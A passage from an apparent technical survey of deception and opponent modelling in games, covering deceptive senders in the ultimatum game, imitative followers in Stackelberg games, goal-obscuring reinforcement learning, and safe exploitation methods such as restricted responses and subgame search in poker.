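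The receiver gains by refusing low offers from a threshold sender, because refusals push the offers up, but it only loses money by refusing a random sender, whose next offer will be random anyway. The receiver therefore accepts any offer from a sender it believes to be random, so the deceiver imitates a random sender. The deceiver wants to keep money just as the threshold senders do, but it can also simulate how the receiver's beliefs will change.

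The deceptive sender opens with a fairly generous offer and then offers much less. For example, suppose it offers 0.5 and then 0.1, the receiver accepts the first offer, and all three types start out equally probable. With the error rate that Alon and colleagues set for the receiver, the probability that a threshold sender would open with an offer of x is proportional to exp(−10x). It would offer nothing 63% of the time and 0.5 only 0.4% of the time.

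| | Random sender | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Chance that this type opens with 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Probability after the first offer | 0.914 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| Chance that this type then offers 0.1 | 0.091 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability after the second offer | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold sender would have repeated the offer of 0.5, so the cut to 0.1 convinces the receiver that the sender is random, when it should make the receiver suspicious. From then on the deceiver can offer as little as it likes. The random type makes each offer with probability 1/11, so a long run of low offers is exactly as probable under that type as any other sequence of the same length.

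One offer of 0.5 and eleven of 0.1 would give the receiver 1.6 units in total, although it would expect about 6 from a random sender. In the simulations, the deceiver kept 40% more than the receiver expected if its own threshold was 0.1, and 70% more if its threshold was 0.5. The receiver went on believing that the sender was random. (A later section describes the anomaly detector that Alon and colleagues built to warn the receiver when no type on its list fits.)

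### The argument about depth of reasoning

Alon and colleagues rank agents by how many layers of modelling they contain. A level −1 agent does not model anyone. A level 0 agent models its opponent as level −1, a level 1 agent models its opponent as level 0, and so on. The receiver in the ultimatum game is at level 0 and the deceiver is at level 1. Their argument that the receiver cannot see through the deceiver can be laid out like this:

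1. The modeller's list contains only opponents that reason less deeply than it does.
2. A deceiver one level above the modeller chooses its actions by simulating the modeller.
3. To represent that deceiver's reasoning, the modeller would need a complete model of itself, which an agent with a finite number of layers cannot contain.
4. An opponent that is missing from the list has a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero.
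5. The deceiver knows the list and the updating rule, so it can predict what the modeller will believe after any sequence of actions.
6. Therefore, the deceiver can lead the modeller to the wrong belief that pays best, and further evidence will not lead the modeller to the right one.

A richer list of types would make premise 1 false. A type only has to give the probability of each action after each possible history, without representing the opponent's reasons. The receiver could add a "baiter" type that opens with an offer of 0.5 or more and never offers more than 0.2 afterwards, with equal probabilities within each range. If the baiter starts at 1% and the other three types at 33% each, the generous opening nearly doubles the baiter's odds against the random type, and each low offer then multiplies them by 11/3. After three low offers, the receiver would consider the baiter more likely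 than the random type and could start refusing.

If the deceiver knows about the new type, it can mix in some generous offers to avoid looking like a baiter, but those offers cost money. Imitating the random sender perfectly would mean giving away half of every unit. A longer list of types therefore reduces the profit from this kind of deception even if the modelling agent never identifies the deceiver.

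A catch-all type would make premise 4 false by reserving some probability for opponents that no other type describes, but it protects the modeller only if the modeller responds to it cautiously. To update the catch-all's probability, the modeller has to decide how likely each action would be under it. The obvious neutral choice is to make all actions equally likely, which is how the random sender behaves in the ultimatum game. So the receiver in effect already had a catch-all type, and its mistake was to accept every offer from it.

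Adding another layer of reasoning helps against one deceiver but leaves the modeller open to the next. Alon and colleagues show this with a zero-sum game in which one of two payoff tables applies for all 12 rounds and only the row player may know which. The players learn their payoffs only at the end. The numbers are the row player's winnings, which the column player loses:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
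|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

An informed row player who expects random replies prefers Top under Table 1 and Bottom under Table 2. A level 0 column player therefore treats Bottom as evidence for Table 2 and replies with Left, which would lose it nothing under that table. If Table 1 applies, a level 1 row player can open with Bottom to prompt Left, which then earns the row player 4 a round.

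A level 2 column player expects the trick, so it correctly infers Table 1 from the deceiver's misleading choice of Bottom and chooses Right, which earns it 2. The deceiver's list of possible opponents doesn't include level 2 players, so it attributes these replies to random error and keeps losing. In every pairing that Alon and colleagues simulated, the agent with more layers did better.

### Imitating a type that is on the list

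The modeller can be fooled even if the opponent's true type is on the list, because the opponent can imitate another listed type. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies this in games where one player, the leader, commits to a mixed strategy and the other, the follower, responds to it. The leader needs to know the follower's payoffs to get the Stackelberg value. If it has to learn them from the follower's responses, the follower has a reason to respond misleadingly.

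In their example, rangers can patrol one of two areas and a poacher attacks one. The rangers gain 1 for catching the poacher in area 1 and 0.99 in area 2, and lose 1 if they patrol the wrong area. The poacher loses 1 if caught. The value of a successful attack depends on black-market prices, which only the poacher knows:

| | Successful attack on area 1 | Successful attack on area 2 |
|---|---|---|
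| Type A poacher | 3 | 1/3 |
| Type B poacher | 1 | 1 |

If the rangers knew they faced type A, they would patrol area 1 three quarters of the time, which would make both areas worth 0 to the poacher. By the usual convention, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, so the poacher would attack area 1 and the rangers would earn 0.5. Against type B, the rangers would patrol each area half the time and earn 0.

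To find out which type they face, the rangers could spend 60% of their patrols in area 1 for a while. Type A's best response is to attack area 1, and type B's is to attack area 2. But a type A poacher who understands the test will attack area 2, giving up an average of 0.8 per attack. The rangers then conclude that they face type B and patrol the two areas equally. The poacher now attacks area 1, as type B would, and earns an average of ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 per attack, whereas an honest type A would earn 0. The rangers' payoff drops from 0.5 to 0.

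Gan and colleagues suggest that the rangers instead patrol area 1 very slightly more than half the time when they think they face type B. Area 2 then becomes type B's better target. A type A poacher who wants to pass for type B must also attack area 2, for an expected payoff of ½ × ⅓ − ½ × 1 = −⅓, which is worse than the payoff from behaving honestly. If the two types are equally common, the rangers' average payoff under this policy is 0.2475. It would be 0.25 if all poachers were honest, and 0 if the rangers did nothing to deter type A poachers from imitating type B.

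This remedy only works if the imitator has to keep acting as the type it imitates. A type A poacher who passed the test and then went back to attacking area 1 would still earn nearly 1 each time until the rangers changed their minds. This is another case of the get-taught-and-exploited problem, which Gan and colleagues rule out by assuming that a follower always responds as the type it claims to be.

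A good policy is also hard to compute when there are many types. Gan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/n of the best possible payoff, where n is the number of types. The problem is manageable if n is small and fixed. A fast algorithm also exists if the leader may randomise among several strategies for each claimed type and considers only policies under which the follower does best by being honest.

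### Inventing payoffs

Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, remove the list altogether and let the follower behave as if it had any payoffs it likes. In this example, the leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Top | 1, 0 | 0, 0.1 |
| Leader plays Bottom | 0, 1 | 0, 0.1 |

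An honest follower plays Left as long as the leader plays Bottom at least 10% of the time. The leader therefore plays Top 90% of the time and earns 0.9, while the follower earns 0.1. If the follower instead behaves as if Right were worth 0.99 to it, it plays Left only when the leader plays Bottom at least 99% of the time. The leader has no better option than to play Bottom that often, so it earns 0.01 and the follower earns 0.99.

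Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower can bring about any pair of leader strategy and follower response that gives the leader at least its maximin value, the most the leader could guarantee against a follower that only wanted to hurt it. The follower plays the chosen response if the leader commits to the strategy in that pair, and responds in ways that hurt the leader to any commitment the leader would otherwise prefer. The follower can quickly compute the best such pair for itself and fake payoffs that produce it. An honest follower with those payoffs would respond the same way, so the leader cannot expose the deception by checking the responses for consistency.

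In a zero-sum game, the maximin value is the game value, so faking payoffs gains the follower nothing. In other games, the leader can lose the whole advantage it expected from committing first. The rangers' maximin value is about −0.0025, and a type A poacher who imitates type B already holds them almost to that value. Inventing payoffs instead would raise the poacher's own earnings only from 1 to 1.005.

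Sometimes the leader benefits from being deceived. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma described by Gan and colleagues, a follower pretends to prefer mutual cooperation to defecting against a cooperator. The leader then feels safe committing to cooperate, and each player loses 1 instead of the 2 they would each lose if both defected. This again depends on the follower keeping up the pretence, because it would lose 0 instead of 1 if it defected after the leader committed.

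### Keeping an observer undecided about a goal

An observer can also try to infer where an agent is heading. The bank robbers Ornik and Topcu describe could plan a misleading route because they knew how the police would interpret it. In 2021, Liu, Yang and colleagues proposed the ambiguity model, which needs only a rough model of the observer. It is designed to keep the observer undecided, so it is closer to concealment than to baiting.

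The method uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. A Q-value is an estimate of the total future reward from taking an action in a particular situation and acting well afterwards. The agent chooses its actions as follows:

1. It starts with a set of possible goals, one real and the others fake, and learns separate Q-values for each.
2. For each goal i, it adds up how far its actions so far have fallen short of the best ones for that goal: Δ_i = Σ [Q_i(s_t, a_t) − max over a of Q_i(s_t, a)], where s_t is the situation at step t and a_t is the action taken.
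3. It estimates the probability that the observer gives to each goal, P_i, as proportional to exp(Δ_i) times the goal's initial probability.
4. It discards any action that makes too little progress towards the real goal.
5. From the remaining actions, it takes the one that would leave the observer most uncertain, as measured by the entropy −Σ P_i log₂ P_i.

Suppose an agent on an open grid can move in eight directions. A straight step is 1 unit long and a diagonal step is 1.41 units long. The real goal is 20 squares east and the only fake goal is 20 squares north.

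| First step | Wasted cost if heading for the real goal | Wasted cost if heading for the fake goal | Probability of the real goal | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0 | 1.41 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| North | 1.41 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| North-east | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The agent goes north-east, whereas a deceiver trying to plant a false belief would have gone north. After ten diagonal steps, the observer still considers the goals equally likely, but the agent can't get closer to the real goal without revealing it. The next step towards the real goal raises the observer's estimate of its probability to at least 80%, and the step after that raises it to at least 94%. The journey is at least 28.3 units long, compared with 20 for the direct route.

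### Learning to hide a goal by trial and error

Liu and colleagues calculated the Q-values from a complete description of the environment. Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, found that the ambiguity model works poorly when the agent has to learn the Q-values by trial and error. The model trains a separate honest agent for each goal, and each mostly explores the direct route to its own goal. The ambiguous route runs between the direct ones, where the honest agents have had little practice, so their Q-values there are inaccurate.

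Lewis and Miller's version trains the agents for all the goals together while following the deceptive policy, so they practise on the route the final policy will use. Each agent proposes an action, and the program discards some proposals and selects from the rest as before. Every agent learns from the result, even if another agent proposed the action.

Early in training, the program also has to choose partly at random. Otherwise it tends to favour the agent with the largest Q-values, and that agent then collects more reward and gains even more influence.

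In tests on 40 grid layouts with an observer that only watched, this version reached the real goal by routes about 1.1 times as long as the shortest one, compared with about 1.6 times for the original method, which was trained by trial and error. Both gave away the real goal less than an honest agent did. The original sometimes appeared more deceptive than it was because it never reached the goal and so never revealed it.

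Lewis and Miller then tested the agents against a "pirate" that moves at the same speed, estimates which goal is real and heads for the most probable one. The pirate wins if it catches the agent at the real goal. These are the average capture rates on the discrete maps:

| Agent | Captured |
|---|---|
| Lewis and Miller's version | 54.0% |
| Ambiguity model with a complete description of the environment | 57.1% |
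| Honest agent, taking the direct route | 64.5% |
| Ambiguity model trained by trial and error | 79.5% |

With ten trials on each of the 40 layouts, the 3-percentage-point gap between the top two could easily be luck. The 10-point gap between the honest agent and Lewis and Miller's version is probably real, but it is smaller than they expected.

They found two kinds of feint that backfired. In one, the agent made the pirate less confident about the real goal without changing its best guess. If the pirate's confidence falls from 90% to 60%, the pirate keeps going the same way while the agent loses time on the detour. This often happened near the end of a journey, when the pirate was already fairly sure. In the other, the agent convinced the pirate that a fake goal was real, but the fake goal lay on the pirate's way to the real one, so the pirate still got closer to it.

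Both failures come from rewarding uncertainty rather than its consequences. In Ornik and Topcu's framework, misleading the observer is worthwhile only to the extent that it raises the agent's reward. The ambiguity model replaces that reward with entropy and doesn't take the pirate's location into account, so it doesn't distinguish useful detours from useless ones.

### Hidden roles

The same gap between belief and payoff appears in *Rescue the General*, a game that Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) built for *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*. Four blue players know where a general is, and at least two of them have to drag him to the edge of the map. One red player tries to find and kill him, and one green player just harvests trees. Only the red player can see everyone's team, so the blue players have to cooperate without knowing who is on their side.

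Aitchison and colleagues gave the red player a bonus for actions that would mislead the others about its role. For each observer, the bonus is −log ρ, where

ρ = (probability that a red player would take this action) ÷ (average probability of the action, weighted by how likely the observer thinks each role is)

This ratio is the factor by which a Bayesian observer would multiply its probability that the player is red. Suppose the weighted average is 20%. If a red player would take the action 10% of the time, ρ is 0.5 and the player gains a bonus of about 0.7; if 40% of the time, ρ is 2 and the player loses about 0.7. An observer who already knows the player's role learns nothing about it from the action, so ρ is 1 and the player gets no bonus for trying to fool them.

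The player must also estimate what each observer thinks it has seen. Firing at the general reveals red's role only to an observer who realises whom red is shooting at. During training, a separate network learns to predict the other players' beliefs, using their actual predictions as targets. Aitchison and colleagues remove this network after training, so the finished player acts only on what it can see.

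They limited the reasoning to two layers, meaning what one player believes about another's beliefs, citing simulations by De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij in which further layers brought little benefit. If that holds more widely, ever deeper layers of deception and modelling may matter less in practice than the logical argument suggests.

The bonus seems to have made the blue players' beliefs less accurate. By the end of training, they assigned an average probability of 0.617 to the other players' true roles when they faced deceptive opponents, and 0.707 when they faced ordinary ones. A blue player who relied only on the number of players in each team would have scored 0.659. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that deception left the blue players worse informed than if they had seen nothing. But each group had only four training runs, with margins of error of 0.07 to 0.08, so the gap between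 0.617 and 0.659 could be due to chance.

Red's results improved much less. Its average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale where −10 means blue rescued the general and 10 means red killed him. A draw by timeout is worth 5 to red, so red must still have lost about four games in five. The gain appeared only at the end of training. The blue players were learning too, and although deceptive opponents slowed them down, they eventually found a winning strategy.

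Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. Either deception is worth little in this game or it is hard to discover by trial and error. But the green player became increasingly deceptive without any bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had learned to pass for green, so blue players became hostile to any player who looked green, and green had to hide its role to survive.

### Planning for the adversary's response

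A deceiver can avoid useless feints by predicting the adversary's actions as well as its beliefs. *Dynamic Hypergames for Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies with Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that does this. The agent has a task with several subgoals, such as visiting places in a certain order. The adversary doesn't know the task, so it guesses the current subgoal from the agent's past actions and tries to block it.

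Li and colleagues model this as a hypergame, in which each player responds to its own version of the game. The adversary plays as if its guess were right. The agent knows this, so before each move it predicts how the move would change the adversary's guess and what the adversary would do next. It then chooses the strategy with the highest probability of completing the task. By this measure, a feint has no value unless it changes the adversary's movements, and it is a mistake if it sends the adversary closer to the real target.

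This makes the deceiver depend on its own model of the adversary, which can also be wrong. The adversary may update its guesses differently than the model predicts, or it may reason one level deeper, like the column player who recognised that Bottom was misleading. Li and colleagues therefore added a monitor that compares the adversary's behaviour with the agent's predictions during play and warns the agent when the two no longer match.

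## Hedged responses to an uncertain model

A modeller that doubts its model of an opponent can choose a strategy between equilibrium play and the best response to that model. It then earns less than the best response would if the model is right, but loses less if the model is wrong.

*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) analyses this trade-off in matching pennies. It measures how far the modeller's payoff falls short of what a best response to the opponent's true strategy would have earned. The missed opportunity is the largest possible shortfall when the modeller's belief is correct, and the risk is the largest possible shortfall when the belief may be wrong. Equilibrium play earns 0 where a best response might have earned 1, so its missed opportunity and risk are both 1. Trusting the belief completely reduces the missed opportunity to 0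 but raises the risk to 2, because the modeller can lose 1 in a round where it could have won 1.

Any strategy that misses at most 1 − λ must carry a risk of at least 1 + λ, for any λ between 0 and 1:

1. Suppose the modeller believes that the opponent always shows tails, and shows heads with probability x. If the belief is right, the modeller earns 1 − 2x, which is 2x less than the best possible payoff.
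2. To miss at most 1 − λ, the modeller must keep x at or below (1 − λ)/2.
3. If the opponent in fact always shows heads, the modeller earns 2x − 1, which is at most −λ. A best response would have earned 1, so the shortfall is at least 1 + λ.

The modeller can achieve exactly these figures by best-responding with probability λ and tossing a coin otherwise. When λ is 0.5, it shows the side it favours 75% of the time. Against a completely predictable opponent, it wins 0.5 a round on average if its belief is right and can lose 0.5 if it is wrong.

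Li and colleagues extend the method to any game with a payoff table by replacing the coin toss with the strategy that has the best worst case. In a fair game where the largest payoff is α and the opponent might play anything, the modeller's missed opportunity is at most (1 − λ)α and its risk is at most (1 + λ)α. No method can improve on these limits in every such game, but better limits are possible in many individual games. The limit on risk is also lower when the possible opponents resemble each other, although this assumes that the true opponent is one of them. The results are much looser for games that move through a series of states. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before and the game's value is zero, the upper bound on missed opportunity is about 400 times the lower bound.

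### Restricted responses

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, make the size of the departure depend on what the model predicts. They imagine that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays as it likes, knowing the modeller's strategy. A hidden chance event at the start of each hand decides which, so the modeller has to use one strategy for both cases. Its equilibrium strategy in this imaginary game is the restricted response (or restricted Nash response), and it maximises

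p × gain − (1 − p) × exploitability

where the gain is what the strategy earns above the game value if the model is right.

Against the opponent who shows heads 70% of the time, a modeller that shows heads with probability x ≥ 1/2 gains 0.4(2x − 1) and has an exploitability of 2x − 1. Its score is therefore (2x − 1)(1.4p − 1). The second factor is negative when p is below 1/1.4, or about 0.71, so the restricted response is to toss a fair coin. Above that point, it is to show heads every time. The change is abrupt because the gain and the exploitability both increase linearly with x.

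The switching point is lower when the model predicts a stronger bias towards heads. It is 0.91 for an opponent who shows heads 55% of the time, 0.56 for 90%, and 0.5 for 100%. A deceiver can therefore get a more cautious modeller to switch by faking a stronger bias.

Equilibrium play always scores at least 0, so the restricted response does too. Its exploitability is therefore at most p/(1 − p) times its gain. When p is 0.5, the modeller can lose no more than it would gain if the model were right. Here too, a deceiver can loosen the limit by imitating a terrible player, because this raises the predicted gain.

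Johanson and colleagues also prove that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability than the restricted response earns more against the model. Such a strategy would have a higher score, but the restricted response already has the highest score possible.

### Why larger games allow a gradual change

In a larger game, the modeller can take risks in some situations and not in others. Suppose a random draw before each round decides whether the players use red or blue coins, and the model predicts that the opponent will show heads 90% of the time with red coins and 55% with blue. When p is 0.6, the restricted response is to show heads every time with red coins and to choose heads or tails with equal probability with blue.

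| Strategy | Gain if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin toss with both colours | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted response with p = 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Best response 60% of the time, fair coin toss otherwise | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Best response (always heads) | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The restricted response gets 89% of the best response's gain and is half as exploitable as the best response. The modeller starts to exploit the blue coins only when p passes 0.91. A poker game has hundreds of decisions or more, with many different ratios of gain to risk, so the restricted response changes in many small steps as p rises.

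Some departures add no risk. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) gives an example from tic-tac-toe in which the opponent answers a corner opening badly. The corner is as safe as the centre against perfect play, so the modeller should switch to it as soon as p is above 0. In another position, the modeller could make a losing move that this opponent fails to punish. That move is worth making only if p is above 0.5.

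*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* measures the trade-off in Leduc hold'em, using exact models of the opponents. Against a player who calls far too often, a restricted response with p = 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. Exploitability stayed below 0.06 chips a hand against every opponent shown when p was 0.3 or less. However, the trade-off varies greatly between opponents. Against a player close to equilibrium, the modeller could gain almost nothing while keeping its exploitability below 0.15. A full best response to the mildest opponent had an exploitability of 3.01, the highest shown.

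### Why mixing whole strategies is riskier

In the third row of the coin table, the modeller mixes complete strategies instead. It gains less than the restricted response and is more exploitable, because it sometimes shows heads every time with the blue coins, where there is little to win.

The problem is worse in poker. If the model matches equilibrium play at most decisions, several actions at those decisions are often equally good against it. A best response can use any of them, however exploitable that makes it. A restricted response favours the safest because it allows for the possibility that the opponent is playing freely instead of following the model.

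*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* compares the two approaches in Leduc hold'em against 24 opponents, with p fixed at 0.5 and the same procedure for estimating models. The mixture gained 0.227 chips a hand, 18% more than the restricted response's 0.193. But the most exploitable mixture could lose 2.04 chips a hand, about 14 times the 0.143 that the most exploitable restricted response could lose.

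Li and colleagues' method also mixes whole strategies. In matching pennies, no other method can improve on its worst-case figures, but its risk is the same however weak the evidence is. If the modeller believes that the opponent shows heads 51% of the time and λ is 0.5, the method has an exploitability of 0.5 for an expected profit of 0.01. A restricted response with p = 0.5 would stay at equilibrium.

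### Tests in hold'em

Johanson and colleagues computed responses to seven programs that play limit Texas hold'em, typically after observing five million hands from each. They chose p for each program so that the restricted response had an exploitability of about 0.1 small bets a hand. The table shows four of the seven, with winnings in small bets a hand. The "worst" columns give each response's worst result against the other programs in the tournament.

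| Program | Won by approximate equilibrium | Won by best response | Worst | Won by restricted response | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 0.036 | 0.137 | −0.231 | 0.085 | −0.023 |
| A60 | 0.093 | 2.170 | −0.701 | 0.582 | −0.045 |
| A80 | 0.041 | 1.048 | −0.557 | 0.293 | −0.029 |
| S1399 | 0.068 | 0.118 | −0.109 | 0.112 | −0.024 |

A60, a failed experiment, can lose more than 2 small bets a hand. It still beat every best response designed for a different program, but it lost to all of the restricted responses.

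Johanson and colleagues ran a second test that is closer to real play, where the opponent may not match any prepared model. In matches of 1,000 hands, a program used UCB to choose among four prepared responses, favouring those that had done well. Against two competition programs they had not used to prepare the responses, the restricted responses won more than equilibrium play did, and the best responses did poorly.

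### Setting p separately at each decision

Using a single p assumes that the whole model is equally reliable, although a modeller usually sees far more of its opponent's early decisions than of its late ones. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, show how much harm this can do. They modelled a slightly over-aggressive hold'em program and assumed that it would call in any situation they had not seen. Even with a million observed hands, raising p improved the restricted response's results against the model but eventually worsened them against the program itself. With fewer than 100,000 hands, raising p made the response both more exploitable and less profitable. Hands that the program had played against itself were of no use, because they left too many situations unobserved.

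Their alternative, the data biased response, sets p separately at each decision point. One version uses

p = P_max × n/(s + n)

where n is how often the modeller has seen the opponent at that point, s is a constant and P_max limits the modeller's trust. If s and P_max are both 1, p is 0.5 after one observation and 0.9 after nine. Where there are no observations, p is zero, so the modeller prepares for the most damaging play there.

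This version did not overfit, even with P_max at 1. A version that did not use the model until it had ten observations also avoided overfitting, but one that relied on the model after a single observation overfit. A version that raised p steadily over the first ten observations gained very little from 100 or 1,000 hands, but did no worse than equilibrium play. It also gained from the hands the program had played against itself.

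Johanson and Bowling show that when P_max is 1, the formula means that the modeller adds up to s imaginary observations at each decision point, lets an adversary choose them, and looks for the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff. In matching pennies with s = 5, seven heads in ten rounds are not enough to make the modeller leave equilibrium, since five imaginary tails would put tails ahead. Seventy heads in 100 rounds are enough. In general, the modeller shows heads every time once heads are ahead by more than s.

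This protects the modeller from small samples but not from a deceiver who knows the rule. The deceiver can show heads until they outnumber tails by six, with no expected loss because the modeller is tossing a coin. It then wins a round by showing tails, which reduces the lead to five and makes the modeller toss the coin again. Another head restores the lead, again with no expected loss. By repeating this, the deceiver wins an average of 0.5 a round, as much as it would from a count-based learner that tosses a coin at ties. Lowering P_max to 0.9 only reduces this to about 0.44. To prevent such losses from building up, the modeller needs to limit its total loss, for example by risking only what it has already won in expectation.

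### Adjusting only the rest of the hand

A restricted response covers the whole game, so the modeller must recompute it whenever the model changes. Subgame methods start from a blueprint, a strategy for the whole game computed in advance, and improve only the part still to be played.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, introduced Safe Exploitation Search. When a hand reaches a new subgame, the program uses its model to estimate which cards the opponent holds, given the play so far. It assumes that the opponent will play perfectly from then on. For each hand the opponent might hold, the margin is how much less the opponent can earn with it than against the blueprint. The program looks for the strategy with the highest value of

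α × average margin + (1 − α) × smallest margin

The average is weighted by the estimated probability of each hand, and α sets how far the program trusts the estimates. For example, suppose the program thinks there is a 90% chance that the opponent is strong, and has three strategies to choose from:

| Strategy | Margin if the opponent is strong | Margin if the opponent is weak | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
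| Cautious | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Tilted | 0.6 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Greedy | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.85 |

The program chooses the cautious strategy if α is below 0.37, the greedy one if it is above 0.62, and the tilted one in between. A deceiver who has bet a weak hand to look strong would profit from the greedy choice.

Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how much exploitability this search can add, but only if (2τ + 1)α is less than 1, where τ is the largest proportional difference between the estimated probability of a hand and its probability if the opponent were playing equilibrium. If the program estimates that some hand is twice as likely as at equilibrium, τ is at least 1, so α has to be below one third. With τ = 1, the term that search adds to the limit is ten times as large at α = 0.3 as at α = 0. Unfortunately, τ is largest when the opponent appears to be far from equilibrium, which is when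 there is most to gain.

They tested the method in Leduc hold'em and in flop hold'em, a version of Texas hold'em that stops after the first three public cards. In flop hold'em, a restricted response did not converge within ten seconds of computation. With about 190 seconds, it won roughly as much as Safe Exploitation Search but was much more exploitable.

They also tried a variant that trusts the model's predictions for the rest of the hand, using estimates with small errors. The table compares both versions with the same search at α = 0, where it ignores the model:

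| Trust in the model | Exploitability, Safe Exploitation Search | Exploitability, variant | Winnings, Safe Exploitation Search | Winnings, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% lower | 18% higher | 21% higher | 68% lower |
| 0.7 | 1.4 times | 4.6 times | 17% higher | Loses |
| 1 | 1.9 times | 33 times | 36% lower | Loses |

The two trust settings are not exactly equivalent, but Safe Exploitation Search did better at every trust level above zero. Exploiting an opponent based on an estimate of their current cards seems safer than relying on a prediction of every later action.

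### Never more exploitable than the blueprint

Ge and colleagues remove the need to choose α. Their method, OX-Search, maximises the average margin but rejects any strategy whose margin is negative for any hand. In the example above, it always chooses the tilted strategy. The method guarantees that the adjusted strategy is never more exploitable than the blueprint, which they call adaptation safety.

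They illustrate it with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the blueprint plays paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays scissors wins an average of 1/4 a round. If the modeller switches to playing rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, it wins 1/4 a round from this opponent instead, and its exploitability is still 1/4.

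A deceiver cannot expect to win more by baiting such a modeller than it could by best-responding to the blueprint. But a weak blueprint gives a weak guarantee, and a perfect one leaves the modeller little room to exploit its opponent. In matching pennies, a modeller whose blueprint is a fair coin toss has to keep tossing the coin, even against the player who chooses heads 70% of the time.

To find the strategy efficiently, OX-Search solves a modified subgame in which the opponent can leave with what it would have earned against the blueprint. The opponent stays if some hand would earn more by staying, and a weight β sets how much this counts against the strategy. With a fixed β, the extra exploitability is at most the game's range of payoffs divided by β.

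The method also guarantees a payoff in the subgame at least (1 − ε)δ higher than the blueprint's, even if the opponent plays perfectly from then on. Here δ is the largest margin that some strategy achieves for every hand at once, and ε measures how far the program overestimates the probability of any hand. If the program estimates 60% and the true probability is 30%, ε is 0.5. The guaranteed improvement is zero if the blueprint is already perfect.

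In tests by Ge and colleagues, OX-Search was less exploitable than its blueprint in both Leduc and flop hold'em, however inaccurate its estimates were. Safe Exploitation Search was less exploitable than its blueprint only in flop hold'em. When the opponent no longer matched the model, OX-Search won the most in both games. A restricted response did better in Leduc when the model was nearly right, but became worse as errors grew. The test opponents were close to equilibrium, so all these differences are at most a few hundredths of a big blind per hand. Ge and colleagues tested the rival methods at only one trust setting, 0.3.

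### Exploiting mistakes that come later

Both subgame methods ignore mistakes the opponent has yet to make. Milec and colleagues show how this can lower the modeller's payoff, using a game of Battleships on a two-by-two board where each player hides a one-square ship. The opponent always shoots at the top-left corner last, so the modeller can win every game by hiding its ship there. An earlier search method that looked one or two opponent moves ahead, and assumed perfect play after that, earned only the game value of 0.25. It found the winning corner when it looked three moves ahead.

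Their own method lets each player choose from a short list of complete strategies where the search stops. For the modelled opponent, it replaces the list with the model's predictions, but the modeller still assumes that the opponent follows the model only with probability p. This method found the corner at every search depth.

In Leduc hold'em with full trust in an accurate model, the newer method won more than twice as much as the earlier one against two of four opponents with extreme habits, and at least as much against the other two. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, it won only 2% more than the earlier method. With two strategies on the modeller's list, the program could not find an unexploitable strategy even at p = 0. A deceiver might also be able to fake late mistakes while losing little, for example by making them only in small pots.

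All these guarantees are for two-player zero-sum games. With more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a fixed payoff, so the baseline for safety is less clear. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026) addresses the multiplayer case.

### Learning from recordings of the opponent

Sometimes the modeller has recordings of an opponent but cannot practise against it, like a football team preparing for a match. In *Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2023) consider every possible opponent that acts as recorded in the recorded situations, whatever it does in others. They look for the strategy with the best worst-case result against these opponents.

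A maze game illustrates this, in which the first player to reach an exit wins a prize from the other. The modeller can head for exits worth 1, 16 or 256, and the opponent for exits worth 4 or 64. In the recordings, the opponent's rival always heads for 256 and the opponent always heads for 64. A modeller that simply imitates the recordings concludes that the opponent will always head for 64, so it goes for 16. But the real opponent responds by taking the exit worth 4 first. The recordings don't show how the opponent would react to a move towards 16, so the conservative strategy heads for 1 and wins it.

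In a second case, the recordings include games where the rival headed for 16 and the opponent still went for 64. The conservative strategy now goes for 16 and wins it, while a strategy that doesn't use the recordings still gets only 1.

To find such strategies in larger games, Wu and colleagues train the modeller against a stand-in opponent. They reward the stand-in for beating the modeller but penalise it for departing from the recorded actions. They tested the method in four scenarios of Google Football, a simulated football game, against five opponents in each. These are the average win rates:

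| Scenario | Conservative adaptation | Best response to an imitation of the opponent | Training without recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three against one, defending | 61% | 40% | 30% |
| Three against one, attacking | 83% | 75% | 74% |
| Run, pass and shoot, defending | 59% | 47% | 46% |
| Counterattack, defending | 84% | 59% | 43% |

The conservative method did best against 17 of the 20 opponents and tied for best against one. In a simpler chasing game, it also outperformed restricted responses at every value of p that Wu and colleagues tried.

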